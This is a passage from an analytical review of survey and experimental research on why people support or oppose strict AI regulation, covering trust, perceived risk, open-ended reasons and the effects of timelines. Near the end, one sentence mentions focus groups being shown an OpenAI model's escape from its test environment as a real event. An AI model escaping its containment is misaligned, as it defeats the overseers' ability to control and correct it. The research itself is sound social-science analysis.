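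Adding perceived risk to the model shrinks the coefficient for trust in companies from −0.27 to −0.14 for slowdowns and from −0.11 to roughly zero for bans. How much of this drop should be attributed to trust depends on the direction of causation. Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust in companies may matter mostly through its effect on how risky AI seems. If so, the full model understates the importance of distrust, and the trust model gives the better estimate of its total effect. But if people become afraid of AI first and then start to distrust its makers, the trust model attributes some of the effect of fear to distrust. The data fit both explanations, so they don't show where in these ranges the effect of trust lies.

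Distrust of companies therefore seems to predict support for slowing AI better than it predicts support for banning it. A slowdown is a natural remedy for companies that rush, while a ban on smarter-than-human AI would apply equally to careful and reckless companies.

Conservatives supported bans slightly more than liberals in the baseline model (0.11), but the difference shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.04 once the model included trust and perceived risk. By 2026, the AI Policy Institute found that Democrats supported a temporary ban more than Republicans did. The questions were different, but we would not expect the gap to reverse in three years if politics were a lasting cause of support for bans.

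### Why trust in government has a positive coefficient

People who trusted government on AI were no more likely than others to support a slowdown (the raw correlation was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero). But the coefficient on trust in government is clearly positive in every model that includes trust in companies.

The reason is that people who trust governments tend to trust companies too (the correlation is 0.50), and trust in companies goes with less support for a slowdown. With two predictors, the standardised coefficient of the first is:

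β₁ = (r₁ − r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ is the correlation of support with government trust (−0.05), r₂ is its correlation with company trust (−0.41), and r₁₂ is the correlation between the two kinds of trust (0.50). The formula gives (−0.05 + 0.205) / 0.75, or about +0.21. Adding trust in AI products as a third predictor raises this to 0.23, the same as in the trust model.

The same formula gives −0.51 for trust in companies. Someone one standard deviation above average in trust in government is typically half a standard deviation above average in trust in companies. Trust in government raises that person's predicted support by 0.21, but the extra trust in companies lowers it by 0.26, so the two effects nearly cancel.

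Distrust of regulators is associated with lower support only when comparing people who trust companies equally. Even if the coefficients were fully causal, an increase in trust in all institutions would probably change support very little. Support would increase only if trust in regulators rose without a similar rise in trust in companies, and even then only modestly.

The positive coefficient also depends partly on how Bullock and colleagues measured trust in government. Only one of their three questions asked how much people trust governments. The other two asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI development and to enforce the rules effectively. Someone may think governments have this power but expect them to use it badly.

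When the analysis used only the direct question about trust, the full-model coefficients fell from 0.16 to 0.08 for slowdowns and from 0.12 to 0.08 for bans. Both were still positive but only just statistically significant. About half of the slowdown result therefore depends on the questions about power, which suggests that people are more willing to support rules they think government could enforce. The raw correlations for the direct question were negative, at −0.28 for slowdowns and −0.20 for bans. On that measure, people who trust governments on AI were less likely than others to want strict rules, because most of them also trust companies and AI products.

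### What the measures combine

Only one of the four statements in the perceived-risk index is about extinction, so the index's coefficient of 0.59 is not strong evidence that fear of losing control of AI drives support for bans. The average respondent leaned slightly towards disagreeing that AI was likely to cause human extinction (3.86 out of 7) and towards agreeing that it may harm future generations (5.07). Averaging the four answers is reasonable because they are correlated, but the average doesn't show which of them matters. The survey data are public, so a researcher could enter the four answers separately and test whether the extinction answer still predicts support for a ban after controlling for the more ordinary harms.

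The ban index is also mixed, because someone could support its ban on AI sentience out of concern for the machines, without fearing them. Bullock and colleagues took some of their inspiration from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's proposed moratorium on research that could create conscious experience in machines. The sentience ban had the highest average support of the three bans (4.82).

The format of the survey questions also gives perceived risk an advantage over trust, regardless of how important each is. All four risk statements and all three ban statements used the same agree-or-disagree scale, and agreement always meant more risk or more support for a ban. People who tend to agree with poll statements therefore score higher on both, which strengthens the correlation. The slowdown index contains a reversed statement that partly cancels out this tendency, which may partly explain why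 the coefficient for slowdowns is lower. Two of the three questions about companies had "yes", "no" and "not sure" as answers, so a shared format strengthens the correlation less for trust in companies. Bullock and colleagues tested for this kind of bias and found that a single common factor accounted for 37% of the variation in the answers, below the usual warning level of 50%, but they do not regard the test as conclusive.

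Perceived risk is much closer in meaning to support for a ban than trust is. Thinking that AI may harm future generations is almost a reason for a ban in itself, whereas getting from distrust of a company to support for a ban takes several more steps of reasoning. In a regression, the predictors closest in meaning to the outcome usually predict it best, even when a less closely related belief caused them.

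None of the three models controls for when people expected very capable AI to arrive. If expecting it soon makes AI seem riskier, the coefficient for perceived risk includes the effect of that expectation.

### A larger survey in which perceived risk matters less

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found a much weaker link between perceived risk and support for regulation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults through online panels, with at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Before the main part of the study, a conjoint experiment on the design of AI rules, they asked how strongly people agreed that "AI requires regulation". The average answer was 5.28 out of 7.

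They also asked whether AI is more of an opportunity or a risk to human society. People who answered "risk" scored 0.63 points higher on support for regulation than those who answered "opportunity", with country, demographics, trust, knowledge and ideology held fixed. That difference is about the same size as the gap between the most and least educated (0.66) or between high and low earners (0.62). The education figure is less reliable because few people with little schooling were surveyed in several countries, and the researchers counted some of them up to 17 times to compensate. The model explained 15% of the variance, compared with 46% for Bullock and colleagues' model.

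People who knew more about AI also tended to support regulation more. The 23% who correctly answered three factual questions, on recognising an AI application, an AI company and deepfakes, scored 0.26 points higher on support than the rest. Only the deepfakes question comes close to giving people credit for alarming beliefs about AI, as Bryson Gillette's test did.

Left–right ideology and trust in government had no significant association with support. Trust in technology firms had a slight positive association, the opposite of what Bullock and colleagues found. In the main model, people with high trust in these firms scored 0.13 points higher on support than people with low trust, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lundgren and Tallberg ran an alternative model that counted anyone who answered 5 or more as a supporter. In that model, people with high trust had about 30%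 higher odds of being supporters, a difference significant at the 5% level. The evidence for a positive link is weak, but there is no sign in the survey that distrust of companies makes people want regulation.

People who called AI neither an opportunity nor a risk were the least supportive of regulation, scoring 0.21 points below those who saw an opportunity. Some of them may have no view about AI and choose the middle answer to every question. The result also means that optimism about AI does not necessarily lead people to oppose regulation, at least when the question is this general.

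### Why the two surveys may disagree

Comparing the correlations in the two surveys helps show where they disagree. The figures for Bullock and colleagues use their direct question about trust in governments, the closest match to the other survey's measure.

| Pair of answers | Bullock and colleagues | Lundgren and Tallberg |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk and trust in companies | −0.39 | −0.37 |
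| Perceived risk and trust in government | −0.31 | −0.26 |
| Trust in government and trust in companies | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Perceived risk and support | 0.60 (slowdown), 0.64 (ban) | 0.11 |
| Trust in companies and support | −0.41 (slowdown), −0.26 (ban) | 0.04 |
| Trust in government and support | −0.28 (slowdown), −0.20 (ban) | 0.06 |

The big differences between the two surveys all involve support for regulation. The other beliefs are related in much the same way in both surveys. People who see AI as risky tend to distrust companies and governments, and people who trust companies tend to trust governments too. Careless answers in the larger survey, where 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, cannot be the main explanation for the differences, because carelessness would have weakened these correlations too.

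The results most likely differ because the surveys asked about different policies. Almost anyone can agree that AI requires regulation, including AI enthusiasts who want rules on privacy or deepfakes. Supporting a ban on AI smarter than humans means giving up its possible benefits, so support for a ban should depend much more on how dangerous a person thinks AI is.

The format of the questions probably contributed. Lundgren and Tallberg measured support for regulation on an agree-or-disagree scale but perceived risk on a scale from opportunity to risk, so a tendency to agree with statements would not make the two correlate. In their survey, the belief that correlated most strongly with support (0.23) was that countries should solve global problems together even if they lose some sovereignty, and that question also used the agree-or-disagree scale.

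Pooling seven countries could also lower the overall correlation between perceived risk and support for regulation, because Chinese respondents were both the most optimistic about AI and the most likely to say that it requires regulation. The regression compares people within the same country, so this does not explain the modest 0.63-point gap. But the regression gives one average for all seven countries, and trust in government may mean something different in China and in Germany. A strong link in the United States could look weak in that average. Lundgren and Tallberg report no separate regression for the 2,012 Americans, which would be the fairest comparison.

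The meaning of trust in government may also have changed. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about confidence in the national government as a whole, and by December 2025 the US government favoured innovation and industry-led rules. Trust in a government that does not want to regulate gives people little reason to support regulation.

In Lundgren and Tallberg's larger survey, the coefficient for trust in government doesn't become strongly positive after controlling for trust in companies. This follows from the formula for a two-predictor coefficient. The coefficient became strongly positive in Bullock and colleagues' data only because trust in companies correlated with opposition to a slowdown. With Lundgren and Tallberg's correlations, the formula gives about 0.05, almost the same as the raw correlation of 0.06.

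### Strict rules and any rules in the same survey

The German study from 2025, *Understanding support for AI regulation*, avoids most of these problems because the same people answered both a general question and a question about strictness. It used telephone interviews with 1,506 people aged 14 and over, which the polling firm Forsa carried out for the German government in June 2023. Respondents said whether there should be legal requirements for AI, and whether the European Union's planned AI rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough.

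The researchers built a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect the survey answers and each answer's probabilities depend on the answers with arrows pointing to it. They used an algorithm to search for the arrows that best fitted the data, repeated the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the survey, and combined the results. In the resulting network, an arrow runs from fear that AI will become uncontrollable to views on the EU rules, and another from those views to wanting legal requirements. No arrow runs directly from fear to wanting legal requirements.

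Fear of losing control of AI predicted views on strictness well. Among people who strongly agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable, 48% thought the EU rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. But this fear barely predicted whether people wanted legal requirements at all. Estimates calculated from the network put support at about 91% among those who strongly agreed and 88% among those who strongly disagreed. With 90% of the public in favour, there was little disagreement to explain. Even among people who called the EU rules too strict, 73% wanted some legal requirements.

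The contrast looks even sharper in the study's headline figures, where fear of losing control accounts for 87.7% of the variance in views on the EU rules but only 0.4% of the variance in wanting legal requirements. The 87.7% is misleading if read as a share of all disagreement between people. The probabilities in the study imply that this fear explains only about 9% of the variance in whether people think the rules are too weak. The 87.7% makes more sense as a share of the much smaller variation that the network can predict.

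About 77% of respondents had not heard of the EU rules, yet only 8% said they didn't know whether the rules were strict enough. Many people must have been judging rules they had just learned about. Answering "not strict enough" may have been another way to express unease about AI, in which case that answer would be linked with fear even if neither caused the other. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since believing the rules are weak could make AI seem harder to control.

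The German survey did not measure trust in government or companies, so it cannot show whether distrust would also predict views on strictness. Voting intention predicted whether people wanted legal requirements, with 94% in favour on the left and 88% on the right. Among people who saw AI as an opportunity, however, the network contained no direct link between voting intention and support for legal requirements.

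### Pauses, licences and the expectation of superhuman AI

A similar contrast appears between two strict policies in the United States. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) surveyed 2,444 adults in April 2023 for Rethink Priorities, a think tank that funded the research itself. A pause on some AI research was supported by 51% and opposed by 25%. The question mentioned technology leaders on both sides. A larger majority, 70%, wanted a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates the approval of drugs.

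Elsey and Moss used regression to estimate how each belief was related to support for each policy, holding the other beliefs at typical values. Support for a pause was higher among people who expected AI to do more harm than good, those who worried about it in daily life, and those who thought it more likely to cause human extinction within 50 years. Only the expected balance of good and harm reliably predicted support for an FDA-style agency. Worry and a higher perceived risk of extinction were also associated with more support for the agency, but not robustly.

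Fear of catastrophe seems to predict support for a pause better than support for licensing. People can want an agency to approve AI, as with drugs, without believing that it might kill everyone. Attitudes to government may matter more for licensing than for a pause. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want the agency, but the parties did not differ on a pause. Elsey and Moss suggest that some people may have pictured the industry pausing voluntarily.

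The survey also asked how likely AI was to eventually become more intelligent than people. About 67% thought this at least moderately likely, and 15% thought it not at all likely. Elsey and Moss do not name this expectation among the beliefs associated with support for a pause, and comparisons between groups also give little reason to think it matters much. Older people and women were more doubtful that AI would overtake humans, yet more supportive of a pause. If this expectation were the main source of support, both groups should have been less supportive, unless something else about them outweighed it.

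Timelines could still affect support. A person might support a pause because superhuman AI seems likely and extinction therefore seems possible. A model that holds the perceived chance of extinction fixed would leave out this indirect effect. The question was also about whether AI would ever surpass people, so it could identify those who think it never will but not those who expect it in a century.

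Only 9% of respondents thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, but 22% thought so for the next 50 years. Answers to the 50-year question depend on both how soon people expect AI to become powerful and how dangerous they think it will be, so either belief could explain the link between these answers and support for a pause. To separate the two, a survey would need to ask separately when people expect superhuman AI and how likely they think humans would be to keep control of it.

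### Separate beliefs or one general concern

These models treat beliefs about AI as separate variables that can be held fixed one at a time, but many people's beliefs may not be so separate. In 2025, Rethink Priorities asked 2,818 US adults how far they agreed with several positions on AI, as part of a larger survey called Pulse. One position stressed severe dangers to humanity, another stressed ethical problems such as bias and loss of privacy, and a third called for faster development. People who agreed with one of the first two positions tended to agree with the other, although campaigners often treat severe dangers and ethical problems as rival priorities.

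Some respondents saw a different version of the ethics position, which put present-day problems ahead of more speculative harms. Those who agreed with it still tended to agree that AI poses severe dangers, although the two positions are in tension. This may partly reflect a general tendency to agree with statements, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because respondents who agreed with faster development tended to agree less with the other positions.

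Pulse did not measure support for regulation. But if fear of catastrophe and concern about bias mostly occur in the same people, an index of perceived risk will measure both, whichever questions it contains. The coefficient of 0.59 that Bullock and colleagues found for bans may then reflect a general unease about AI more than any particular belief about what it will do. Elsey and Moss found something similar for worry. Expecting more harm than good had a stronger link to worry than expecting extinction did, and expecting superhuman AI had a weaker link than either.

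That unease may even be older than people's opinions about AI. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 US adults in spring 2021, well before ChatGPT. Following an earlier survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, they asked separately whether AI should be "carefully managed" and whether the government should regulate it. Zhang and Dafoe had found that most Americans wanted careful management but disagreed about who should be in charge, which is more a question of trust than of danger.

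O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured general values instead of trust. They found that views on individualism and equality, aversion to risk, and scepticism about technology were all important predictors of attitudes to AI. Expecting to benefit from AI predicted support for using it but not support for governing it. This fits Lundgren and Tallberg's later finding that optimists also tend to want regulation.

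Their measure of scepticism about technology combines two beliefs that later studies tried to separate. It includes the statement that new technologies are more about profits than better lives, which is close to distrust of companies, and the statement that technology has become "dangerous and unmanageable", which is close to fear of losing control. If a general suspicion of technology produces both beliefs, a regression that separates them is splitting a single attitude, and small differences in wording could decide which belief gets the larger coefficient.

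O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assumed that values shape opinions about AI and not the reverse, which is plausible because most people had hardly thought about AI in 2021. But they acknowledge that a model with different causal directions can fit the same correlations equally well. This problem is greater for perceived risk and support for a ban, since a person can form both opinions at once while answering the survey.

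## The reasons people give in their own words

In most of the surveys covered so far, respondents said whether they shared beliefs that researchers had chosen. Open-ended questions show which reasons come to mind without a prompt. People who disagree that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority most often say that other problems matter more. Some say the danger is far off, and only a few say that AI will stay under human control. People who worry about AI talk mainly about jobs, lost skills, false information and who will benefit.

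### Why some people reject extinction risk as a priority

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (Moss and Sleegers, 2023) reports a survey of 1,101 US adults by the think tank Rethink Priorities. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement and briefly explained their answer. The researchers analysed in detail only the 342 explanations from the 31.2% who disagreed.

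One researcher sorted these answers into themes, and a second reviewed the results and sorted the answers again. An answer could fall under several themes, but it counted toward a theme only if it stated the idea outright. For example, "AI is nothing to worry about" would not count as a denial that AI could cause extinction, although it implies one.

| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Belief it reflects |
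|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | None of the four |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | Unclear, because it gives no mechanism |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Timeline scepticism |
| AI will be under human control | 8.8% | Misalignment scepticism |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | None of the four |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% | Misalignment scepticism |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | Unclear |

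Many people who put other priorities first objected to the comparison in the statement. "It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote. Others brought up climate change, which the statement does not mention. Of those who disagreed, 7.9% said both that other problems mattered more and that AI was not yet a threat, the most common pair of reasons in the study. Half of those who disagreed gave at least one of these two reasons. A person can hold either view and still think that AI will eventually be very dangerous.

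Timeline scepticism came up more often than misalignment scepticism. The two reasons that reflect misalignment scepticism together account for at most 13.8%, compared with 21.6% for "not yet". But 23.4% said only that AI would not cause extinction, and their unstated reasons could reverse the order. Some may have assumed that people could always switch off a dangerous machine, and others that such a machine would never exist.

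The shares add up to only slightly more than 100%, so most people seem to have given just one reason. The low figure for control therefore shows only that few people chose to write about it. More of them may have believed that AI would stay under control.

### What "not yet" and "control" can mean

Many of the "not yet" answers were about what AI can do now, whereas timeline scepticism is a belief about the future. One person pointed out that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not even take dictation reliably. Another thought AI might become a serious concern in a few years, which is not a sceptical forecast. Only some respondents made long-range predictions, such as that AI would pose no extinction-level threat within the next century. Rethink Priorities found it striking that many people treated AI's current limits as reason enough not to worry now. These people may have assumed there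 would be time to respond later, but they didn't say so.

The answers about control also combine different beliefs. Most respondents in this group thought that a machine must obey the humans who made it. "It will only do as programed", one wrote. This is a clear case of misalignment scepticism, and it fits poorly with the fact that modern AI systems learn much of their behaviour from data. A smaller number thought AI would be safe because people could and would regulate it. That argument relies on confidence in regulators, and it fails if nobody passes the rules. One respondent thought companies clearly had control of their AI because they had filtered out illegal and sexual content, which is partly a judgement about the companies' competence.

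Distrust of regulators was not among the themes. The closest published comment came from someone who feared governments using AI on their own people more than they feared a rogue AI. But people had little reason to bring up regulators, because the statement they were asked about doesn't mention laws, agencies or companies. A person can also agree that the risk deserves attention while doubting that officials would regulate AI well. A question about licensing would be a much better test of whether this distrust leads people to oppose strict rules.

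### Disagreeing with the statement is not opposing regulation

Some people who disagreed with the statement wanted strong controls on AI. One, who expected AI to improve daily life, said it "does need to be controlled, like nuclear weapons". Another denied that AI could cause extinction but wanted it carefully monitored. By contrast, a third person accepted that some rules might be necessary but did not want them too strict.

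National estimates also suggest the two opinions are distinct. In an earlier survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. In April 2023, 70% had told Rethink Priorities they wanted an FDA-style agency for AI. If the 59% and 70% figures apply to the same population, at least 11% of Americans wanted the agency without agreeing with the statement. Some of these people would have been neutral or unsure, so the comparison doesn't show how many of those who disagreed wanted strict regulation.

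Some people may also have disagreed with the statement because of its wording. Rethink Priorities points out that "alongside" can mean that AI is as important as pandemics and nuclear war, that it is roughly the same kind of threat, or only that it belongs on the list. Someone who read it the first way could disagree with the statement and still want governments to spend heavily on AI safety.

The figures describe this sample better than they describe the country, because the researchers did not weight the answers to match the US population and half of the people who disagreed were 30 or younger. Within this group, 43.3% of those below the median age said other priorities mattered more, compared with 27.8% of those above it. Older respondents were more likely to deny that AI would cause extinction (28.4%, compared with 19.1% of younger ones), which made the two reasons about equally common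 in the older half, though the evidence for that age difference is weaker. Most American adults are over 30, so "other priorities" may be a less dominant reason nationally than in this sample, where 36% gave it.

The researchers also did not code the answers of people who agreed with the statement. Many of those people may think dangerous AI is decades away too, but want to start preparing now. Without knowing how common timeline scepticism was among people who agreed, we can't tell whether it helps explain why the others disagreed.

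### What worried people bring up

Two years later, Pew Research Center did roughly the reverse in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), analysing the reasons of people who were worried. It found that 57% of US adults rated the risks of AI to society as high or very high. Asked for their main reason, 27% of this group said AI would erode human abilities and connections, 18% mentioned its effect on accurate information, 17% doubted people's ability to control it, and 11% feared crime and other misuse. Only 6% of adults rated the risks as low, too few for Pew to analyse their reasons.

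The 17% who mentioned control are about 10% of all adults. Far more people say they fear losing control when a pollster raises the idea. In the German survey behind *Understanding support for AI regulation*, about 70% agreed at least somewhat that they feared AI would become uncontrollable. The surveys come from different countries, and Pew asked only for the main reason, but a gap this wide suggests many people have this fear even though it isn't the first one they think of.

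People also raise familiar worries less often in their own words than when they see them on a list. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic interviewed 80,508 users of its chatbot Claude in December 2025. An AI interviewer asked how AI might develop in ways that went against their values, and other AI tools sorted the answers. In North America, about 25% of users raised jobs or the economy. When Anthropic (2026) gave a national sample of 51,993 Americans a list of 20 possible harms, 64% said they were worried about job loss. Claude users are probably keener on AI than most people, which may explain part of the gap, but even among Americans who used AI at work every day, 54% expressed this worry when they saw it on the list.

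Existential risk was the least common of the 13 main concerns in the interviews, at 6.7%. This category included uncontrollable and misaligned AI as well as extinction. More than twice as many people (14.7%) raised concerns about governance, such as missing laws or weak democratic oversight. The interviewees used an AI company's product and had chosen to talk to its AI, and they discussed their hopes before their fears, so the results are a poor guide to what the wider public would say.

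The US polling firm Slingshot Strategies recorded 1,087 US adults answering open-ended questions aloud between March 23 and April 3, 2026, then transcribed and categorised their answers for *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026). When asked how they felt about AI in general, the largest group (33%) was concerned but had mixed feelings. The most common worries were lack of regulation, job loss and misinformation. A few said that even the people building AI did not seem to be in control of it.

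People brought up regulation before Slingshot asked about it, but "lack of regulation" explains little about why they want rules. A person who says it may think companies will behave badly if left alone, that AI is dangerous whoever builds it, or that the government has been too slow. Slingshot did not ask about strict regulation, so readers cannot link any of these worries to support for strict rules.

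Most of the later questions were much more leading. Before asking how people felt, Slingshot told them about an executive's warning that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, and about sexualised images that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had produced. After hearing the jobs warning, 48% expressed fear about AI replacing workers or firm opposition to it. That figure measures reactions to an alarming forecast, so it isn't comparable with the 21.6% in the 2023 study who said, without prompting, that AI was not yet a threat.

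### Distrust of companies and of government

Distrust of companies comes up readily in these conversations. Most of Slingshot Strategies' respondents knew too little about individual AI companies to tell them apart, but those with opinions often focused on whether companies put profit before the public good. One woman quoted in *FOCUS POLL*, the firm's summary of the results, thought many of the companies were trying to do good but still expected them to cut corners on safety for the sake of profit.

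Distrust of government does not seem to stop people from wanting regulation. Critics of AI interviewed for a Miami Herald article thought that people in Washington, especially President Trump, were protecting Silicon Valley, but they still wanted regulation, or at least a debate about it. They doubted the government's willingness to act, which is a reason to demand that it act. Doubts about its competence could instead lead people to oppose licensing.

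The Independent Center, which studies independent voters, interviewed 15 of them on video in March 2026 for *What Does Main Street Really Think About AI?* (2026). It asked whether politicians, regulators and technology executives were making decisions about AI with ordinary people in mind, and almost everyone said no. But only two participants wanted AI substantially curtailed or shut down, and the most common request was for labels on AI-generated content. Since nearly everyone shared the distrust, it cannot explain why those two wanted to restrict AI so much more than the others did. Fifteen people are too few to show how common either view is, and the question did not separate distrust of regulators from distrust of companies.

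One of the two, a 21-year-old from New York, feared that elites would run AI and that it might become smarter than humans. She described both as part of losing control. Many people seem to use "control" this loosely. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), from the technology policy think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes focus groups in which young Americans feared that AI was shifting control from workers to employers. A British focus group participant quoted in *UK Compass* said of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us."

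The ambiguity affects the statistics too. Pew Research Center illustrates the fears about control in its survey by quoting a man who thought society would be "too slow to regulate and control AI". His complaint is at least partly about regulators, so Pew's 17% probably overstates the share of worried Americans whose main fear is misalignment.

### Reasons people may make up afterwards

People do not always know why they hold an opinion. Rethink Priorities warns that the reasons in its study may be post hoc rationalisations, explanations people construct after reaching a view. Someone might disagree with the statement because it sounds alarmist, then look for a respectable argument and settle on climate change. People can also have several reasons for an opinion, each sufficient on its own. Someone who thinks AI is both far off and easy to control may mention only that it is far off, and would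 still disagree after learning that it was close.

Other open-ended surveys contain signs of this. Loss of human abilities was the most common reason Pew's respondents gave both for rating AI's risks as high and for rating its benefits as low. They may have reached both judgements by thinking about lost skills, but people who simply dislike AI could also have given the same familiar complaint twice. In Slingshot's survey, opinions of Grok depended less on the chatbot than on how people already felt about Musk.

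Slingshot's respondents also leaned against using AI in war when asked about it in general. But when they heard that the US military had used AI to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, the largest group supported that use. Some distinguished between AI that analyses data and AI that makes decisions, which would make their two answers consistent. Others may not have held their general objection as a firm principle.

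If stated reasons drive opinions about regulation, people who give different reasons should differ in how much regulation they want. *Understanding support for AI regulation* is one of the few studies where this can be checked. The German pollsters asked everyone who saw AI as a risk, or as both a risk and an opportunity, to explain why. They coded the answers, and the researchers grouped them into five themes: jobs, loss of control, misuse and weak regulation, data and misinformation, and effects on society. In a separate network for these respondents, the five themes were closely linked to one another. The researchers describe direct links between wanting legal requirements and both voting intention and views on the EU's planned rules, but they describe no direct link to any of the five themes.

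This is only weak evidence that the reasons don't matter, because nearly everyone in the survey wanted legal requirements. The theme of misuse and weak regulation also combined fear of bad actors with doubts about the law, so the study could not measure distrust of regulators separately.

Interviewing the people who said "not yet" in 2023 again would show whether AI's limits were their true reason for disagreeing. Much of what they said about those limits is now out of date. By the summer of 2026, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) could present an OpenAI model's escape from its test environment to focus groups as a real event. If AI's limits were the true reason, many of these people should have changed their minds. If they still disagree but now give a different reason, the original one was probably a rationalisation, or only one of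 several.

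## Evidence on timelines: does expecting powerful AI soon raise support?

People who dismiss AI as not yet a threat seem to imply that they would take it more seriously if it were close. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* similarly predicts that support for AI legislation will grow if people expect very capable AI within five years. Only one published experiment seems to have varied the arrival date in the texts participants read, and earlier dates made no difference to support for the policies it covered. But it was a weak test, because the texts barely shifted participants' own expectations of when AI would arrive. Surveys over time don't settle the question either, because worry about AI rose sharply around 2023, then largely levelled off while the technology kept improving.

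### An experiment that varied the arrival date

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults in March 2024 for *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), published in *The Journal of Politics*. They randomly assigned people to read one of three texts or to join a control group that received no timeline. In each text, experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers ranging from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Depending on the text, this "transformative AI" would arrive and put people out of work in 2026, 2030 or 2060.

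Respondents then estimated when their own job and other people's jobs would be automated, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for several policies, including limits on automation, job retraining and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

Shorter timelines generally did not increase worry about job loss or support for any of these three policies. Menon and Zhang compared readers of all three texts, taken together, with the control group and found more concern about unemployment caused by technology, but no change in policy preferences. According to *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an account from Menon's university, UC Merced, readers predicted that automation might come somewhat sooner, but the texts did not meaningfully change their views on when job losses would occur.

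When the texts were analyzed separately, only the 2060 text significantly raised worry. The researchers suggest that a distant date may have seemed more credible than a claim that disruption was imminent. A reader who finds it absurd that AI could replace teachers and nurses within two years may dismiss the whole warning, including the part about job loss. But the evidence that the 2060 text worked better than the others is weak, because one text can reach statistical significance and another narrowly miss it even when their true effects are the same.

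Menon and Zhang also think that beliefs about automation are hard to change. They based the study on construal level theory, a psychological theory that people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely, so a threat should feel more real as it approaches. Their results did not fit that expectation, but they do fit a wider body of research in which making a risk feel closer does not necessarily increase support for policies against it. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they did not test how credible people found expert forecasts, so their explanation for the 2060 result is still a guess.

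### How far the null result reaches

UC Merced presents the findings as a challenge to the idea that making technological threats feel more immediate will mobilise support for regulation or safety nets. This is reasonable for safety nets, but the survey questions don't support it for strict AI regulation, because none of the policies was a pause, a licence or a ban on advanced AI. The closest policy, limits on automation, restricts how employers use machines rather than what developers may build.

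Timelines could affect support for these policies differently. Retraining and basic income help people cope once AI has arrived, while a pause delays its arrival. Someone who comes to believe that AI will take over most work within two years could lose interest in retraining, because it takes too long, and start to favour a pause. The warnings in the texts were also about jobs, and a person who fears losing control of AI might respond much more to a date for superintelligence than to a date for unemployment.

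The bigger problem is that the texts hardly moved expected dates. If a text works only by changing when people expect AI, its effect on support is a product of two numbers:

effect on support = years by which the text brings the expected date forward × points of support added by each year

Suppose that a text brings the date forward by one year, and that each year adds 2 percentage points of support. The text then raises support by 2 points. If Menon and Zhang split their sample evenly, each of the four groups had 610 people. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly divided, the margin of error on the difference between two such groups is:

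1.96 × √(0.25/610 + 0.25/610) ≈ 0.056, or 5.6 points

An experiment of this size would have only about an 11% chance of detecting a 2-point effect. To have an 80% chance, it would need about 9,800 people in each group, or a text that made readers expect powerful AI four years sooner. Pooling the three texts helps only a little, cutting the margin of error to about 4.6 points. Rating scales with several steps usually give more precise results than yes-or-no questions, but could not make up for a sample 16 times too small.

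By the same calculation, a null result would rule out very little. If support were identical in two groups whose expected dates differed by one year, the margin of error would still allow each year sooner to add as much as 5.6 points of support. At that rate, support for a policy would be 56 points higher among people who expected superintelligence in five years than among those who expected it in 15. This experiment would probably have missed the effect of timelines even if they were the most important belief.

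An average effect of zero could also result from opposite reactions, if an early predicted date for powerful AI makes some readers want limits and others want their own country to build it first.

The experiment still shows that a short text with an alarming date did little to change minds, at least in early 2024. A similar text might be more believable now. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* raises the same issue about an experiment on generative AI and policy preferences from mid-2023, when ChatGPT was still new. It notes that people may see more risk to their own jobs as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more widely.

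### Experiments that show what AI can do

Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, found that workers' perceived chance of losing their job to automation causally affected their policy preferences. This makes it more likely that Menon and Zhang found no effect because their texts left beliefs largely unchanged, rather than because such beliefs don't matter.

Showing people what AI can already do may be more persuasive than giving them a date for powerful AI. A 2025 experiment by Massimo Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of large language models (the technology behind chatbots) performing the most frequent core task in their occupation. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, report that the videos affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not support for ordinary redistribution. Basic income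 is a form of redistribution, so support for it, the outcome Menon and Zhang chose, may respond less to news about AI than support for regulation does. But a video of a machine doing a person's job makes the threat more personal as well as more immediate, so the experiment can't show that people's views changed because they expected powerful AI sooner.

Battiston and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in October and November 2024, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read nothing, and the others read one of three statements by a fictitious politician. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised policies to protect workers. Among those who read nothing, 64% said politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points. Each group had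 roughly 3,000 people, so the margin of error was about 2.5 points, less than half that in the worked example.

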